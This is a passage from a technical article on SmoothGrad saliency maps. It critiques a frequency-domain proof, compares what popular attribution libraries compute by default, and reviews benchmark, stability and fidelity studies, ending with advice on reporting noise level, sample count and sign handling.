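For the sine, this formula predicts an attribution proportional to k² exp(−2k²σ²). At kσ = 2, the attribution would fall to 0.03% of its value at σ = 0, but the direct calculation gives 50%. In the correct answer, the exponential factor multiplies only the wave of frequency 2k, and there is also a constant term, k²/2, which the formula lacks.

The error is in Appendix A.3 of the study. The proof defines a function as the convolution of the gradient with √p and correctly finds its power spectrum, because convolving two functions multiplies their spectra. It then treats the total square of this function as equal to the expected squared gradient. But the expected squared gradient is

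∫ G(y)² p(y − x) dy = ∫ [G(y)√p(y − x)]² dy,

which contains the product of the two functions. Multiplying two functions convolves their spectra, so each frequency of the gradient spreads over its neighbours and none of its power disappears.

Apart from a factor that depends on σ, the right-hand side of the formula is the square of the signed smoothed gradient at noise level √2·σ, summed over all inputs. The noise level is larger because the square root of a Gaussian density with standard deviation σ is, up to a constant, a Gaussian density with standard deviation √2·σ. The formula cannot describe a particular input, because shifting a function leaves its power spectrum unchanged. For a function of one input variable, it would give the same attribution at every x.

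Confining the sine to a very wide window gives it an ordinary Fourier transform, which an endless sine lacks. As long as the noise stays well inside the window, the direct average near the window's centre is still about k²/2 once kσ is large.

The same study's formula for signed gradients does not have this error, and its band-pass description of signed SmoothGrad is correct, but that description does not extend to SmoothGrad-Squared. The study also correctly concludes that SmoothGrad-Squared can rank pixels differently at different noise levels, but its proof relies on the faulty filter, under which wide noise favours slow variation. For the score sin(10x₁) + sin(20x₂) at 10x₁ = 0 and 20x₂ = π/2, the squared plain gradients are 100 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With wide noise they become 50 and 200, so x₂, which has the faster wave, now ranks above x₁.

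### Choosing the noise level, or averaging over it

Mehrpanah and colleagues use their formula to choose σ. They look for the noise level that maximizes the cosine similarity between the filter's shape and the score's power spectrum. To find it, they add up all the entries of the SmoothGrad-Squared map, multiply the total by σ^(5/2), and choose the σ that gives the largest result.

This rule has no solution for the sine, because the average squared gradient approaches k²/2 while σ^(5/2) keeps growing. The same happens with the logit of a ReLU network, whose average squared gradient tends to a constant, usually positive, as σ grows.

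Mehrpanah and colleagues do find a maximum, but with a different kind of noise. They consider added noise unsuitable for the rule because it can enlarge the input, so they use a weighted mixture of image and noise. They also limit the noise to the level at which the classifier's uncertainty stops behaving as expected. The image in the mixture gets dimmer as the noise gets stronger, so the average is centred on the dimmed image instead of x and is no longer the Gaussian convolution of G² evaluated at x. The rule may still be a useful heuristic, but the study's justification for it does not hold.

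Their second proposal, SpectralLens, averages the squared maps over all noise levels from zero to the maximum, which removes the need to choose one level. The error affects the interpretation that each noise level contributes one band of frequencies, but not the definition of SpectralLens.

A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's squared average is largest. The study interprets a low value as a sign of high frequency. On the sine with added noise, the squared average is largest at σ = 0 where cos(2kx) is positive, and at the highest σ available where it is negative. ArgLens would therefore show where x lies on the wave, regardless of the wave's frequency.

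### What common software computes

PAIR's library, the original code for SmoothGrad, has a "magnitude" setting that is on by default. This setting squares every gradient before averaging, as the extract in Snyk's *How to use the saliency.base.SaliencyMask function in saliency* shows, so the default result is SmoothGrad-Squared. The code takes no square root after averaging, so a pixel with half the gradient of another appears a quarter as bright before any clipping. Turning the setting off gives the signed average.

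This default makes it hard to tell whether some published maps use squared gradients. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), for example, used PAIR's library with 100 samples, so its smoothed maps would be squared unless the researchers changed the setting.

MONAI, a library for medical images, also squares by default, but adds a square root. It computes

√(g₁² + … + g_n²)/n,

with the division by n outside the root. This equals the root-mean-square gradient divided by √n, so it converges to zero as the number of samples grows. At the default of 25 samples, the values are a fifth of the root-mean-square gradient. The ranking of pixels is the same as for SmoothGrad-Squared, and rescaling the map for display hides the problem. But a comparison of raw values from runs with different n would be misleading.

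By default, Captum's noise-averaging tool, NoiseTunnel, takes a plain average of the maps it receives. Captum's usual gradient method, Saliency, returns absolute values unless the user sets "abs" to False. With both defaults, the result is therefore the average of the gradients' absolute values.

With the same combination, Captum's VarGrad option returns the variance of the gradients' absolute values. For the sine with wide noise, that variance is about 0.095k², compared with 0.5k² for the signed gradients. Captum also computes variance as the mean of the squares minus the squared mean, without correcting for the number of samples. At its default of 5 samples, the result is on average 80% of the true variance.

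Xplique, a library for Keras models, is the only one of the four that averages signed gradients by default. Its default sample count is 50. Its documentation quotes Smilkov and colleagues on smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel and gives the matching formula.

### Tests that remove pixels

Squared gradients gained much of their reputation from a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took the pixels that a map ranks highest in each training and test image and replaced them with the average colour. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means that the map had identified more useful information. They repeated the training five times for each setting and used three datasets, from which they made 540 modified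 versions in total.

Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. On ImageNet, removing a random 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with retraining.

Plain gradients did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad with 15 samples also did worse than both random and a single gradient. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues found that these two methods gave similar maps, which they attributed to the average gradient often being small compared with the typical size of individual gradients. In the decomposition above, G_σ² is then small and V_σ makes up nearly all of the squared map.

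The poor result for ordinary SmoothGrad may have more to do with signs than with smoothing. Squaring a single gradient map, without any noise, moved it from below random to slightly above. Squaring cannot change a ranking by absolute value (apart from the way the colour channels combine), so the benchmark must have ranked the unsquared maps by signed value. Such a ranking puts the most negative derivatives last. After 90% of the pixels are removed, the remaining ones have the strongest negative influence, and they probably lie on the object too. This would explain why plain gradients did worse than random choice, and why the gap was widest at 90%.

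Sampling error is another likely cause. With 15 samples, the square of a signed average has expectation G_σ² + V_σ/15. If G_σ² is less than V_σ/15, sampling error accounts for more than half of this expectation.

ROAR therefore provides little evidence about SmoothGrad maps that show the absolute value of a well-converged average. It provides better evidence that averaging squares over noisy copies helps, because SmoothGrad-Squared also far outperformed a squared single gradient. Part of that gain may come from the shape of the maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so when scattered pixels are removed, a retrained network can recover much of the lost information.

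Mehrpanah and colleagues later tested squared gradients on ImageNet images without retraining. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better. Each score has a reported uncertainty of about 0.01.

| Ranking | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.157 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, σ from the cosine rule | 0.187 | 0.170 |
| SpectralLens | 0.169 | 0.149 |

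The rule for choosing σ helped on the vision transformer but hurt on the ResNet. SpectralLens had the best deletion score on the transformer, but plain SmoothGrad-Squared did better on the ResNet. Squaring affected insertion more, the reverse test, where higher is better. On the transformer, the insertion score rose from 0.230 for signed SmoothGrad to 0.375 for SmoothGrad-Squared, and adding the cosine rule raised it to 0.412.

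These tests also ranked the unsquared maps by signed value, so they do not separate the effect of squaring from the effect of ignoring the sign. Ranking by the absolute value of the signed average would separate the two. The advantage in deletion also depended on removing single pixels. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed 3-by-3 patches on the ResNet instead, signed SmoothGrad improved to 0.137, the best deletion score of any method in that comparison.

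## Stability and fidelity measured as the variance grows

Some studies evaluate a map by removing pixels and measuring how the prediction changes. Others compare maps with each other to measure stability and fidelity. A map is stable if it stays similar after a change in the training data, the network or the input. Most of these comparison studies define fidelity as how close the smoothed map stays to the plain gradient at the same input. Increasing the noise variance usually improves stability and reduces fidelity.

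The wavy function shows both effects. Suppose two training runs produce the scores x + 0.05 sin(60x) and x − 0.05 sin(60x), which share a trend but have opposite waves. At x = 0 their gradients are 4 and −2. The smoothed gradients there are 1 + 3s and 1 − 3s, where s = exp(−1800σ²). They differ from each other by 6s, and each differs from its own plain gradient by 3(1 − s).

| σ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
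|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two runs | 6 | 5.01 | 2.92 | 0.07 |
| Distance from the plain gradient | 0 | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.97 |

Neither stability nor fidelity alone makes an explanation correct. A map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but explains nothing, as *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) both point out. The plain gradient has perfect fidelity by definition, but in the second run it is −2 at x = 0, even though raising x by more than about 0.04 raises the score.

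### The first proof of a trade-off

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, were the first to prove that SmoothGrad trades faithfulness for robustness, meaning resistance to adversarial changes in the input. They show that a robust model already has robust explanations. Composing other models with a kernel makes their explanations strictly more robust, but possibly less faithful. They tested this on six explanation methods and four network backbones.

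Tan and Tian say that their argument holds for any model, but a linear score is an exception. Smoothing leaves its gradient unchanged, so there is no trade-off between stability and fidelity. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, describe the two properties as being in tension, with the same exception.

It is less clear how the trade-off depends on the noise setting. Tadesse and colleagues say that Tan and Tian showed the balance is sensitive to a SmoothGrad hyperparameter, δ, but did not show exactly how. In Tadesse and colleagues' own experiments, changing δ could affect robustness and faithfulness in unintuitive ways. Sampling error could be one cause. At a fixed n it usually grows with σ, so two nearby inputs with separate noise vectors can get less similar maps even while the maps' infinite-sample limits move closer together.

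### Bounds for a change in the training data

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, AISTATS 2025) studies a different kind of stability by bounding how much the map can change when one training example changes. The networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, with a step size of at most c/t at step t. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the training loss changes as the weights change.

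The paper's introduction describes the benefit of smoothing as a factor of 1/σ. Theorem 6 gives less. It raises 1/σ to the power 1/(βc + 1), so the bound falls more slowly:

| βc | Effect of doubling σ on the bound | Increase in σ needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain 1/σ) | −50% | 2 times |
| 1 | −29% | 4 times |
| 9 | −7% | about 1,000 times |

A β of 9 is not extreme, since the paper's upper limit on β is at least 90 for a three-layer network. The plain 1/σ follows from one of the paper's lemmas when the training loss is convex, but a deep network's loss is not convex.

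The bound also tends to zero as σ grows, but this has little to do with whether the maps agree. The theorem assumes that any noisy input longer than a fixed length is scaled back to that length. If the score includes this scaling, it is bounded, and by the earlier bound for such scores, the whole map shrinks at least as fast as 1/σ. The distance between two maps then goes to zero even if they look nothing alike. Without the scaling, the logit map of a ReLU network tends to a vector that depends on the weights, so two training runs can still disagree at any σ.

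For fidelity, Ye and Farnia bound the distance between the smoothed and plain gradients by Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the weights. The proof assumes an activation function whose slope changes gradually, which excludes the ReLU, and the bound can fail without this assumption. For f(x) = ReLU(x), treated as a two-layer network with weights of 1, both Λ and m are 1. At x = 0.001 and σ = 0.01, the plain gradient is 1 and the smoothed gradient is 0.54, so the error is 0.46, which is 46 times the bound of 0.01.

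Even for smooth activations, the bound is informative only at very low noise. In a three-layer network whose weight matrices have norm 1, no gradient is longer than 1, so the error cannot exceed 2. For a colour image with 150,528 values, the bound reaches 2 at σ = 0.0026 and 116 at σ = 0.15.

The error at a single input can fall even when its upper bound rises. For the earlier function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), the error at x = −0.1 falls when σ increases from 0.15 to 1.

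The total squared error over all inputs, however, never falls as σ grows, provided that total is finite. Smoothing shrinks every sine wave that makes up the gradient field, and it removes more of each wave as σ grows. The same reasoning applies to stability. Convolution is linear, so the difference between two networks' smoothed gradients equals the smoothed difference between their plain gradients, and every wave in that difference shrinks too. This is true of any two networks, including two that have learned unrelated things.

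### Maps from networks trained on different images

Retraining a network for every changed example would take too long, so Ye and Farnia changed much more of the training data at once. They trained two networks on separate halves or smaller subsets of the data, using ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and measured the average distance between the two networks' maps of the same test images. This distance fell steadily as σ rose, but the distance between each network's smoothed and unsmoothed maps grew.

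Since averaging pushes both curves in these directions for almost any pair of networks, measures that ignore overall brightness are more informative. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that distance-based stability measures diverge from human perception, and propose comparing the most salient features instead. Ye and Farnia took a similar approach on 512 ImageNet test images, using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures, and the overlap between the two maps' 500 brightest pixels. They calculated overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either set. The table gives results for the plain gradient and for SmoothGrad with α = 0.15 and 100 samples.

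| Difference between the networks | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images (ResNet-50) | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training recipe (ResNet-50) | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap, which is better evidence of a real benefit than the falling distance. Even so, the maps from two networks with the same architecture, each trained on 500,000 images from the same dataset, shared only about 109 of their 500 brightest pixels, an overlap of 0.122. Without smoothing they shared about 57, and random choice would give about 5. Sampling error accounts for some of the remaining disagreement, though 100 samples should keep that error fairly small.

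Smoothing did not help every kind of map. For Integrated Gradients, the SSIM between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T fell from 0.268 to 0.242.

The best amount of noise also depends on whether maps are compared by distance or by similarity. Distance kept falling as σ grew, but Ye and Farnia found that similarity was highest at a "proper choice" of σ. This is probably because heavy noise removes detail the maps share as well as their differences, leaving fainter maps in which sampling error is relatively larger.

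### Smoother pictures

Mehrpanah and colleagues, in their 2025 study of complexity and faithfulness, instead measure how grainy a map is. Their measure, expected frequency, is the average spatial frequency in the map, weighted by the power at each frequency, so it is higher for grainier maps. An explanation method implicitly uses a smoother function than the original score, and they define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the gradients of these two functions, summed over the data. Their proxy for this gap is the change in expected frequency from the plain gradient to the method's map.

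The experiments used convolutional networks trained on Imagenette with either ReLU or softplus activations, as well as two standard ImageNet models. Training on Imagenette stopped at a set validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
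| Convolutional, softplus (β = 0.9) | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

SmoothGrad removed about a quarter of the ReLU network's expected frequency but hardly changed the vision transformer's. The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and a plain gradient has an explanation gap of zero by definition.

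The change in expected frequency is a weak measure of faithfulness because it ignores shifts and rotations, so moving all the bright pixels from the dog to the sofa would leave the measured gap at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this invariance as an advantage. They use the measure as a stand-in because the smoother function is often inaccessible, but for SmoothGrad that function is f_σ, and sampling can directly estimate the gap as the squared distance between G and G_σ. The tables also give only one value per method, so they do not show how the trade-off changes with σ.

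### Making the network's own gradient smoother

The softplus result suggests changing the network instead of averaging its gradients afterwards. In 2020, *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* had already proposed both a training penalty that limits how quickly the gradient changes and a noise average that requires no retraining.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, take the training route. They start from a single unit f(x) = H(w·x), whose gradient is H′(w·x)w. Between two inputs x and x′, the gradient changes by at most

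sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖,

so an activation function with a gentler bend gives a more stable map. A ReLU has no finite bound on H″, but Gaussian smoothing gives it one, as the earlier formula for the Hessian shows.

They then compare ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. A third version is trained with an added block that spatially blurs the feature maps, the grids of values inside the network, after an early layer.

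| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Sparseness of the plain gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Output-side instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output-side instability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness in a pixel-removal test, Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

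Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more similar after small amounts of noise were added to the input, and the blur increased this similarity further. But adversarial training also increased output-side instability, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. The blur reversed some of this increase, but for plain gradients, instability was still lowest with ordinary training on all three datasets. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, because a robust network's logits move less, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before.

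On Imagenette, the network with the blur makes about nine times as many errors as the ordinary network. But 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision preferred its maps. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images, they rated their trust in the classification at 3.14 out of 5 for the network with the blur and 2.02 for the ordinary one, although the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate on both datasets. Clearer maps can evidently raise people's trust in a less accurate classifier.

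Robust training does not guarantee stable maps, despite Tan and Tian's claim that robust models give robust explanations "for free". Chen, in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, found that the two kinds of robustness are decoupled. The wavy function shows how this can happen, since its wave moves the score too little to change most predictions but accounts for most of the slope.

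Retraining also changes which function the map explains. If a hospital wants to know why its current classifier flagged a scan, the gradient of a smoother replacement would not explain that decision.

### Which σ is best

Every fidelity measure above uses the plain gradient as the ground truth. Ye and Farnia make this explicit in an appendix, where they train ten networks on separate parts of ImageNet and call the distance from the plain gradient "bias". If the map is supposed to give the slope of f at x, the gap between G and G_σ is indeed error, the best σ is zero, and one backward pass gives the exact answer.

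But people often read a saliency map as an account of what would happen if the image changed by a visible amount. Yeh and colleagues define a measure for this purpose. They perturb the input by a random vector I, use the map Φ to predict the change in the score as I·Φ, and compare this with the actual change. The infidelity is the average squared error,

E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

They describe the map that minimises infidelity as a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients. When I is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ in each input value, minimising infidelity is the least-squares problem that Agarwal and colleagues used for C-LIME, except that the intercept is fixed at f(x), which does not change the slopes. The best map is therefore again the limit of SmoothGrad, the smoothed gradient G_τ(x) at noise level τ. Any other map Φ has an infidelity higher by exactly τ²‖Φ − G_τ(x)‖².

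The best σ therefore equals the size of the changes one chooses to explain. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting changes in the wavy function from x = 0.

| Size of the changes, τ | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad limit, σ = 0.01 | SmoothGrad limit, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0062 | 0.0037 | 0.0250 |
| 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.035 |

The map with σ = 0.05 is the worst of the three for small changes and by far the best for larger ones. As τ shrinks to zero, the target becomes the plain gradient again wherever the gradient is continuous. The two sides of the dispute therefore apply the same criterion to changes of different sizes.

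This also explains an apparent contradiction. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing usually improved stability and fidelity together, while two other papers, by Tan and Tian and by Ye and Farnia, describe a trade-off. If fidelity is measured against the plain gradient, any departure from that gradient counts as a loss. If it is measured over a neighbourhood, smoothing helps until σ approaches τ, and too much smoothing makes the predictions worse again.

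The neighbourhood view also has a weakness. Choosing Gaussian changes makes SmoothGrad optimal almost by definition, but few people want to know how a classifier responds to independent noise in every pixel. Yeh and colleagues also consider removing square patches from an image, which leads to a different optimal map. For the smooth-sky detector described earlier, a map of zeros gives the best linear prediction for noisy photographs at σ = 0.15, but it doesn't explain why a clear sky scored highly.

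Stability alone cannot determine the best σ, because distance measures of stability generally keep improving as σ grows. Combining stability with fidelity to the plain gradient gives a best σ that depends on the weight given to each. For the two training runs at the start of this section, suppose we minimise the squared distance from the plain gradient plus λ times the squared difference between the runs. The minimum is at s = 1/(1 + 4λ), which gives σ = 0.020 for λ = 1/4 and σ = 0.030 for λ = 1.

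Tadesse and colleagues propose stating such weights openly and optimising the map for them directly. The result is generally not a SmoothGrad map. For example, take their loss for matching the plain gradient and add λ times their loss for differences between the maps of nearby inputs, with a Gaussian of width τ defining "nearby". Over the whole input space, the best map multiplies each wave in the gradient field by

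1/(1 + 2λ(1 − exp(−τ²‖ω‖²/2))).

At λ = 1, even the highest-frequency components keep a third of their amplitude, whereas SmoothGrad removes them almost completely. SmoothGrad is the right choice for predicting changes under Gaussian noise, but not for this compromise between stability and fidelity.

The weights should depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when reasoning about what would happen in new cases. Ye and Farnia similarly recommend fidelity for debugging a misclassification and stability for discovering patterns in the data.

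### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey argue that the question of which of two attribution maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each map depends on its own assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. For SmoothGrad, a reader needs to know at least four settings to tell what the map estimates and how accurately.

A report should first give the noise level σ, which Zhou and colleagues rightly call the crucial hyperparameter. It should state σ as a standard deviation and explain why that value was chosen. Others can check a reason such as "we want to explain responses to sensor noise of about 0.02". Choosing σ because the map looked clearest favours maps that match the viewer's expectations. If no particular size of input change matters, maps at two or three noise levels show whether the conclusion depends on σ.

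The input scaling is necessary to interpret σ. The report should also mention any clipping, because it changes the limit.

It is best to report a standard error along with the number of samples n, because the same n can be enough for one network and too small for another. Agarwal and colleagues found that on the company-bankruptcy data, SmoothGrad converged more slowly for a model with 86% accuracy than for a better-trained version with 96%.

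Finally, a report should state how signs were treated, because software defaults differ. An adequate description might read: "We averaged 200 signed logit gradients, adding independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15 to inputs ranging from 0 to 1, without clipping. We took the absolute value after averaging, then the maximum over colour channels. The median standard error was 4% of the brightest displayed value."
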